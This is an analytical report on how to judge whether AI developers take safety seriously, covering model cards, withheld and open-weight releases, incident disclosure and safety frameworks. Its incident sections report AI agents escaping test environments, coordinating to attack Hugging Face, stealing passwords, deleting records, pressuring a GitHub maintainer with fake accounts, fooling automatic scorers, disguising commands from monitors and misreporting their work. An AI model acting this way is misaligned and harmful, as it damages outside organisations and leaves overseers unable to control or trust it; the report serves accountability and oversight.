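The best cards also contain unwelcome results. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment in Opus 4.7 as very low but higher than for its models before Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 was "slightly more misaligned" than earlier models, with no evidence of severe problems. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 was thin, but xAI disclosed in it that the model was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor.

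A long model card can still have gaps. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 cards from nine developers, lists the GPT-6 Astra card at about 28,000 words. Yet in September 2026 the Midas Project complained that OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) covers the complaint and the law that may apply.

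Some developers were already publishing model cards late or not at all in early 2025. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a card about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. That reason was fair, since OpenAI already had more capable models, but a developer that decides which of its models count as frontier can use that decision to avoid writing a card.

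xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out, and published one the following month. It also adopted a safety policy that August and almost immediately broke it by releasing a coding model, according to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. The company then improved. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, covers malicious use and loss of control, and assesses whether the model could help with hacking, manipulation, or biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

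The evidence on Grok 4.5, which xAI released in July 2026, is mixed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company was promoting it for coding and carrying out tasks, which makes its hacking ability especially relevant. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes tests of jailbreaks, requests for help with weapons, self-harm and sycophancy, and xAI warns in it against relying on the model for high-stakes medical or legal decisions without human oversight. However, Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported that the model came without a card. This needs confirmation, because the outlet, Forkast, calls Park a "mind" and seems to publish news written by AI. Either xAI published the card after the launch or Park missed it. If it was late, early customers had to choose the model without knowing the results, although a late card is still much more useful than none.

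### Holding back Mythos and Astra

Safety tests and model cards cost a rich developer little compared with the sales from a new model. Refusing to sell the model, or part of it, can cost much more, so it could be stronger evidence that the developer takes safety seriously.

The biggest decision to hold back a model in early 2026 came in April, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected users, citing its hacking ability. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in virtually every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. The restriction gave software makers time to fix the flaws before attackers could use the model to find them.

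Anthropic hasn't published how much revenue it gave up by delaying the general release. It was taking in about $2.7 billion a month on average in the first half of 2026. If a general release would have raised that by 10%, which is only a guess, two months' delay cost about $540 million. But Anthropic was short of computing power, and if it couldn't have served many more customers, the cost was much lower. A restricted release also benefits a company commercially by advertising how powerful the model is and making it harder for rivals to train their own models on its answers. OpenAI faced suspicion about its commercial motives in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 as too dangerous, then released it nine months later.

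This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic takes misuse seriously, because the danger was specific and Anthropic appeared to make a sacrifice, though it is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, to the public. Within days, the US Commerce Department cited national security and ordered its suspension. Anthropic was therefore ready to sell a model that the government thought too dangerous to leave on the market. The order doesn't prove that Anthropic's safeguards were poor, since similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic released a newer version, Fable 5.1, in September.

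OpenAI gave up less when it reserved GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions for trusted defenders in September. Security professionals outside that group lost a useful tool, and some may have gone to competitors, but OpenAI could still sell Astra for everything else. The limits are weak evidence of what OpenAI would sacrifice, even if they prevent a lot of harm. They may well reflect real concern about attacks on hospitals and power grids, but after what had happened to Fable 5 and Sol, even a developer without that concern would have had good reason to restrict the function most likely to get the whole product suspended. The limits also apply only to customers, whereas the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

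Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users accurately what it had done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and preventing "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models, so OpenAI held back an improvement that many customers would have noticed.

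The cost to OpenAI is hard to estimate because it was already selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had released weeks earlier, so it lost only the extra sales that a better version would have brought. It also had to admit to the problem just before its annual developer conference, where it would presumably have preferred to present a new model.

But a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done is also a bad product. OpenAI had just spent the summer explaining why its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and it could expect customers, regulators and courts to be unforgiving if it knowingly released another with the same tendency. A developer indifferent to safety might therefore have made the same choice. Gina Neff, of the University of Cambridge, told the BBC that the announcement showed how much more OpenAI had to do to make its products safe, while Tony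 Cohn, of the Alan Turing Institute, called it a welcome sign that the company was taking safety seriously, according to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC. Both can be right, because the announcement is evidence of a problem with the model and of a willingness to act on it.

OpenAI may also have kept using the model internally after cancelling the release. Jain said the company wanted development to be safe internally too, but had an "extremely high bar" for releases to users. If staff and internal agents kept using GPT-6.1, the decision protected customers but did less to reduce risks inside the company. The decision would be much stronger evidence of how seriously OpenAI takes safety if the company published the test results, the threshold the model missed, and any limits on its internal use. The decision doesn't seem to have severely hurt OpenAI's standing with investors. Its valuation in November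 was lower than it had hoped, but that could have many causes.

### Releasing the weights

The US government could order Fable 5's suspension because Anthropic controlled access to it. A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer suspend the model, restrict its dangerous functions to trusted users, or notice that someone is misusing it.

Testing before release matters more when people can download a model, because the developer can't withdraw their copies. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous in a way that nobody noticed before release, and that misuse would then cause $100 million of damage a month. If the developer withdraws the model after one month, the expected damage is 5% of $100 million, or $5 million. If downloaded copies stay useful to attackers for two years, the expected damage is $120 million. To bring it back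 to $5 million, the developer would have to reduce the chance of an unnoticed danger to about 0.2%.

An open release therefore needs more testing than a closed one, and some of that testing must be different. Refusals and filters offer little protection once anyone can remove them, so testers need to find out what a determined person could make the model do after retraining it. The Institute's survey listed two levels of access deeper than the helpful-only model, which were permission to retrain the model without safety restrictions and direct access to its weights, but no developer selected either.

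Several developers that release model weights appear to test the least. The Institute found no public mention of external testing for DeepSeek V4 or Mistral Large 3, and Z.ai said it had commissioned none for its model. Open developers can do better, and Free Systems' index includes later cards from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer.

People who favour open weights make a serious counterargument: if attackers can already use an equally capable model, releasing another adds little danger and gives researchers a model they can study without asking permission. Open models also stop a few companies from deciding who gets access to a powerful technology. This argument is strongest for models well behind the frontier and much weaker for a model like Mythos in April 2026, when software makers still needed time to fix the flaws it had found.

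Keeping weights private isn't good evidence that a developer takes safety seriously, because it is also how most of the largest American developers make money. Releasing them can cost a developer sales, but that is a sacrifice for safety only if the developer believes openness makes people safer and has tested whether this is true of the model it releases. Before deciding whether to release weights, a cautious developer could offer the model on its own servers for several months, watch how people misuse it, and publish what it learned.

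## What developers do after an incident

A developer can choose when to publish a safety framework or announce a restricted release, but not when one of its models breaks into another company's computers. The facts of such an incident are embarrassing, lawyers tend to advise caution, and waiting a month may do the developer no harm if nobody else has noticed. An indifferent developer would probably keep quiet, so telling the victims promptly is some evidence that a developer takes safety seriously.

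The dates are also easier to check than most claims about safety. Victims have their own computer logs, and police, regulators and journalists know when the developer first contacted them. Four measures cover most of what an outsider needs to know about the response:

1. how many days passed between the developer's discovery of the incident and its first message to those affected
2. who made the matter public, which could be the developer, the victim, an outside tester or a newspaper
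3. whether people independent of the developer could read the original records and publish what they concluded
4. what the developer stopped or repaired, and whether the same thing happened again.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, models from at least four developers reached external computer systems without permission. Many of the known cases began as hacking tests, in which a model with its usual safeguards switched off has to find hidden data on a practice network.

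The largest incident was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's *agents* (models that use software tools to work through a task on their own). On 8 July, the agents began getting out of OpenAI's test environment and onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In June, OpenAI's models had also reached the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

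Anthropic's models broke into three organisations because a test environment built by an outside partner, Irregular, had an internet connection that neither company knew about. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access. In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 took passwords and reached a real company's database. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

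In a separate test in late July, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model tried to insert malicious code into a stranger's software project on the code-sharing site GitHub and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but he refused. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that 9 of the 43 runs included unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations.

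In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari lists Meta's August case involving Muse Spark among similar failures. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had done something comparable during tests in May. A dash in the table means the answer is not established.

| Case | Notice to those affected | First to go public | Outside examination | What changed |
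|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face (July) | One day after the alert of 19 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | METR, six days on site | Training pauses, stricter isolation, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI and Medicare (June) | 10 September; date of discovery unknown | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, three organisations (from April) | Three days after discovery; one organisation hard to reach | Anthropic, 30 July | METR, under an agreement for at least eight weeks | Hacking tests halted, some training paused |
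| Anthropic, fourth case (January) | By 9 September, after discovery in August | Anthropic, 9 September | METR, under the same agreement | Much wider search of old records |
| UK institute's test of Mythos 5 (July) | Institute told GitHub before publishing | UK institute, 4 August | The institute ran the test and held the records | Anthropic set rules for outside testers |
| Meta (August) | – | – | – | – |
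| Google (May) | – | Wall Street Journal, September | – | – |

### Which date counts as discovery

OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly after the alert of 19 July, telling Hugging Face the next day and the public the day after. But the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lists several earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and getting onto the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, staff traced an alarm from a monitoring tool to a hacking test but decided the test could continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had gained administrator control of a shared server. OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet a day later.

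OpenAI took 1 day, 15 days or 23 days to contact Hugging Face, depending on the starting point. The 1-day figure is the fairest measure of candour about the July attack, since there was no such attack to report on 5 July. The 15- and 23-day figures are a better guide to how seriously OpenAI treated evidence that its models were escaping. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is blunter and describes signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

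Anthropic, by contrast, was quick to notify the affected organisations but slow to find the break-ins. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it found the three break-ins on Friday 24 July and wrote to the organisations on Monday. But the earliest of them dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months, and it missed the January case for about seven. It started looking only after OpenAI admitted its own incident.

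Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained about this in a letter to Amodei. Casar (2026) saw nothing in Anthropic's answers to suggest that its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. Anthropic has admitted that it watched some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. That is poor practice for a company testing how well its models could hack, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic hid anything.

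The Medicare dates look worse than either. OpenAI told the Australian government about the intrusion at least ten weeks after it happened. If OpenAI found the intrusion in early September while searching old records, it may have reported it within days. If it knew in July, it waited most of the summer to tell the government. The date of discovery matters most for judging a developer's candour, and it is missing when a developer gives only the dates of the event and the notification.

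### Who went public first

A voluntary admission is better evidence of seriousness when the developer had a real chance of keeping the secret. OpenAI's chance was small. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had also reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. When OpenAI got in touch on 20 July, Hugging Face replied that the address of an OpenAI server had already turned up in its investigation. (Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.)

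Anthropic could have stayed silent more easily than OpenAI, because neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything. Its decision to publish was therefore more impressive than OpenAI's, although OpenAI had made it easier by publishing first. Anthropic used the comparison to its advantage, listing how its incidents differed from OpenAI's and arguing that they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

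Six weeks later Anthropic largely withdrew that argument. In July it had relied on the models' written reasoning, in which Claude kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Researchers then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. The model behaved much the same when the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", and accepts that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which it hadn't mentioned in July.

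These corrections are to Anthropic's credit, because few outsiders could have forced them. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post about the other case, argues persuasively that a dated correction preserves what a company knew at each stage, whereas a silent change would be a failure. But Anthropic found the fourth break-in while gathering records to hand over to METR, so the prospect of an outside review seems to have improved the company's own search.

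Google's confirmation is the weakest evidence of candour among these cases, since the Wall Street Journal had already reported the story.

### What outsiders could examine

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. On their first visit they worked from about 285 agent records, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. They noted that the selection was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the end, it had given them about 1,300 records with the agents' full reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

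The extra access improved the public's understanding of the attack. In July, Fortune (2026) described models searching Hugging Face's data for answers to their test. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be studying how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. METR also found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the records, although only in small experiments.

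OpenAI limited what METR could investigate and publish. The company could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from the gaps METR marked. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation, its planned fixes and how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry should cover the causes in training and whether the fixes would work, and that it could take weeks or months.

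METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It needed that access because the records were far too long for three people to read. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the analysis, and could not rule out that the model's account was misleading. This arrangement was awkward, but METR was open about it, and a purely human review would have taken far longer.

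Anthropic's agreement with METR has broader terms. It covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It initially lasts eight weeks, with an option to extend. But METR doesn't appear to have published its findings by early December, so for now OpenAI has the better record on outside examination. Anthropic has published one lightly redacted record, of the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library.

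Casar had asked for all the logs. Anthropic said it was withholding the other records to protect the victims, which is a reasonable ground for withholding logs. Casar also complained that Anthropic hadn't said how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised environment in the past year, and a count wouldn't identify anyone. He also asked for a report as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic's September assessment met part of that request by including the results of the rerun experiments.

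The UK institute's test is the only case here in which an outside body had the evidence from the start. The institute and Anthropic published further analyses on 23 October, and the results were bad for Anthropic. In reruns from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack on the GitHub project 83% of the time. Infobae reports that once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of reruns, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit proof that it was dealing with real people.

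### Pauses and repairs

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model behind the Hugging Face attack on 25 July. In August it announced that it had paused some other training for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic then became the second leading lab to reveal a pause in training.

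Anthropic's pause covered its riskier reinforcement learning "environments", the practice tasks on which models train by trial and error. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the pause lasted several weeks. By the end of August the company had resumed outside hacking tests and most of the training, but some environments stayed closed until staff could review them or install a better monitor. The halt evidently didn't reach every outside tester at once, because the UK institute began its troubled test of Mythos 5 two days after Anthropic had stopped its own tests.

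Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy as part of a company-wide effort that began in early April. Most of the teams had met their targets by early summer, before Anthropic knew about any of the break-ins, so the transfer can't be evidence of how Anthropic behaves after an incident. It is nonetheless often counted among the company's responses, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents it as a new step. The transfer was still a sacrifice, since product teams stopped work on most new features. Anthropic also admits that the effort overlooked tests run with outside partners, which is where the break-ins happened.

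Neither company has said how much of its training it paused or what the pause cost. A developer indifferent to safety would probably have paused something too, since carrying on as normal would be risky while customers, Congress and possible litigants were watching. The details of the repairs are more informative. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rules, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. METR's agreement didn't allow it to check such claims.

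The new arrangements failed at least once within four weeks of OpenAI publishing its plan. On 20 September, an agent in training got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September, it had announced a broader pause covering all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

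The repeat failure counts against the August repairs, but OpenAI reacted far better than in the spring. It began a general pause within five days of a single forbidden connection, whereas in the Hugging Face incident eight weeks passed between the first clear signs in May and its first containment measures. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra around the time of the pause. It said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, so OpenAI itself decides when the condition is met.

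Anthropic has published evidence that its fixes are incomplete. In a simulated version of the software package incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The company's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another new monitor, which reviews the models' reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated.

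### When disclosure looks like failure

Press coverage of Anthropic's incidents shows how openness can make a developer look worse than rivals that stay silent or never search for incidents, and so report none. Fortune (2026) opened its story on Anthropic's July disclosure with the hacks and didn't mention the review that had uncovered them until the next paragraph. When Anthropic widened its search, its total rose from three incidents to four, and SecurityWeek ran the headline *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

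This problem affects investigators too. METR wrote that while drafting its report, it was aware that its findings might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that this concern influenced some judgement calls. A body that depends on developers' goodwill for access will always have that worry, which is one argument for legal duties to report incidents.

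The objection is valid but limited, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 100 developers that are serious about safety and 100 that aren't, and 50 in each group have an incident. Serious developers find and report 80% of their incidents, and unserious ones 10%. That makes 40 reports from serious developers and 5 from unserious ones, so a developer that reports an incident has an 89% chance of being serious. Of the 155 developers that report nothing, 60 (39%) are serious.

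Carelessness also causes incidents, however. If only 30 of the serious developers had one, compared with 90 of the unserious, there would be 24 reports from the first group and 9 from the second, and the chance that a developer that reports is serious would fall to 73%. A voluntary report would still be evidence of seriousness. But if a victim or local newspaper reported the incident first, the developer's own report isn't evidence that it was willing to look for problems.

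Anthropic has published enough detail about its searches that outsiders can compare them with other developers' searches. It first reviewed 141,006 test runs. After finding the fourth case, it scanned about 481 million records of many kinds and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found nothing else as serious. Until a developer with a clean record publishes the same information about its own search, that record is weak evidence that its models have stayed within their intended limits.

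A large search isn't enough on its own, since Anthropic's first one was large and still missed a set of runs with internet access. Candour also doesn't undo the harm to the company whose records Claude deleted. Developers should get less credit for candour when incidents repeat. If a developer has promised repairs and then reports another escape of the same kind, the report is still honest, but it is also evidence that the repairs didn't work.

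## Written commitments and who can enforce them

Developers promise repairs after an incident, but they also make promises in advance, mostly in their safety frameworks. A promise is a credible sign that a developer takes safety seriously only if breaking it would hurt the developer. Outsiders must therefore be able to tell when a developer has broken a promise, and someone must have the power to respond.

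### What a safety framework contains

METR proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments but still had no framework in June 2026.

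Most frameworks have four main parts. OpenAI's, called the Preparedness Framework, is a fairly typical example.

- The *threshold* describes a capability that would make a model much more dangerous. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.
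- The *test* is a dangerous-capability evaluation that shows whether the model has reached the threshold.
- The *required safeguard* is what the developer must then have in place. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards before release and tighter security during development. At Critical, it also requires safeguards against misuse and accidents during development, even if it never plans to release the model.
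- The *decision-maker* judges whether the safeguards are good enough. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides.

In September 2026, OpenAI for the first time applied its Critical threshold for hacking to a model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

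The table gives METR's count of how many frameworks include each element.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
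| Internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |

All twelve companies describe how they may change their frameworks, but only six include conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. Cohere includes conditions for neither. METR counts an element as present even if the wording is weak. For example, it counts xAI's statement that the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" as a halting condition.

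### How twelve frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work for SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% if it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Stronger wording earns a higher score, so "we will" scores higher than "we may". The criteria fall into four areas, which count equally towards the total.

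| Developer | Governance | Reducing risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
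| Median of all twelve | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best wording combined | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The last row is the score of an imaginary company that copied the best framework on every criterion. It would get three times the median without inventing anything. (SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, so G42's third place deserves some suspicion.)

Nearly every framework shares several weaknesses. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and the other three scored at most 10%. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. No company gave a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside testers' findings.

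Low scores are to be expected when the benchmark comes from industries that have managed risk for decades, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. But this excuses low scores more in some areas than in others. Nobody yet knows how to calculate the probability that an AI system will escape human control, so companies have no method to copy. Banks, however, have long had risk committees and internal auditors, which AI companies could copy. Governance has the widest gap between the median score (20%) and the score for the best wording combined (75%), which suggests that most companies could have promised more and chose not to.

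The scores measure documents rather than conduct. A developer could have excellent private procedures and a poor framework, or the reverse. Stelling and colleagues consider five developers to be at the frontier, but developers outside that group had the best wording on 16 of the 65 criteria. These companies may have useful practices for the others to copy. But Stelling and colleagues also suggest that ambitious promises are easier to publish if a company is unlikely to have to keep them soon. For example, a promise to stop at a dangerous threshold does not restrict a developer today if its models are years from reaching it.

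### Pause pledges that changed

A promise to stop could require a developer to give up more than any other promise in its framework. Anthropic once described its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic would pause training more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. But that version already had an exception. If a competitor developed the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".

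Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, from February 2026, removed the promise to pause development unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute describes its replacement as "consideration" of a pause, depending on competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

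Other developers' frameworks also make safety requirements depend on what competitors do.

| Developer | What it promises or promised | How competitors affect it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To halt development at a Critical threshold until safeguards are adequate | It may adjust its requirements in response to competitors' conduct |
| Google DeepMind | Earlier versions had pause commitments, which the Institute considers effectively void | Version 3.0 lets it weigh how much risk its model adds to competitors' models; version 2.0 did not |
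| Meta | In its 2025 framework, to stop development if it could not reduce a critical risk | The threshold applied only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |

The Institute's reviewers thought that Meta's pause commitment also became weaker in its April 2026 framework.

Companies argue that it may do little good if only one developer stops. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include these developers, warned in 2025 that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if rivals went ahead with weaker safeguards. Anthropic argued similarly in version 2.2 that if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Anthropic's own model would add little risk. A careful developer that stopped might also lose its influence over laws and industry standards.

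A hypothetical example shows why this argument is appealing and where it fails. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models. If one releases its model, the chance of a catastrophe is 10%. If both do, the chance is 11%, since most attackers need only one model. Each developer can truthfully say that, given the other's release, its own adds only one percentage point. If both act on this reasoning, together they create an 11% risk that they could have avoided by both holding back.

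Each company's exception therefore makes the other's easier to justify. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could lead companies to weaken their standards collectively, and one of the Institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the Institute's reviewers are themselves worried about advanced AI. That may affect how much they think the retreat matters, but the wording has clearly changed.

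A joint agreement would solve the problem in the example. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive had all expressed support for the option of slowing or pausing development. The Institute objects that these statements depend on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms they can verify. A developer can endorse a pause on those conditions without expecting to have to stop work. The statements also don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

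Anthropic at least published its reasons for the decision at length. It also introduced regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals. It promised outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Another gap is that the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't cover hacking, which was Anthropic's reason for withholding Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic deals with that risk in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

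Google DeepMind and xAI gave no clear reasons when they weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for AI research as substantially accelerating progress, for instance to twice the rate of 2020–2024, but it removed the figure and the dates. xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout and no longer promised to have outsiders test its safeguards. It also dropped the specific capability thresholds in an earlier draft from the final version, published in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. This doesn't prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4, but without an explanation, outsiders have little reason to assume a better motive.

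OpenAI's Preparedness Framework now raises a similar question. The framework dates from December 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It presented the rewrite as part of a general tightening of its standards. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides its safeguards into those for research, internal use and public release. The rewrite is the first real test of OpenAI's promise to have specified safeguards before it continues development at the Critical threshold. Outsiders can judge whether the rewrite makes the framework stronger by checking whether that requirement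 remains.

Developers can also pause training without having promised to, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with some of their training in 2026, but then nobody can enforce the pause.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

Before most companies had frameworks, the US government asked them for simpler, voluntary commitments. Seven developers made these to the White House in July 2023, and nine other companies joined later. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights and report what their models could and couldn't do.

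In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed guide based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A zero on security means that a company disclosed nothing that earned a point. It may still guard its weights well, and it has good reason not to publish the details. But a public promise that outsiders have no way to check is very weak evidence. The company could easily publish that an independent security firm had examined its controls, without describing the controls themselves.

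### Who can overrule the chief executive

A framework can set a threshold and still let the person with the most to gain from a launch decide whether to go ahead. The table shows who makes this decision, and who could reverse it, at the main American developers and Google DeepMind.

| Developer | Who makes the decision | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; indirectly, the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
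| OpenAI | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The board, through its Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate governance function" | Unclear |
| Meta | Company leadership | No power for the board in the framework |
| xAI | Not defined | No oversight body |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an executive who approves training and deployment decisions and oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2 of the policy, the officer and the chief executive together made the "ultimate determination". If that means both must agree, the officer could block a release. However, Stelling and colleagues found it unclear whether the officer's job is to make decisions or to challenge them.

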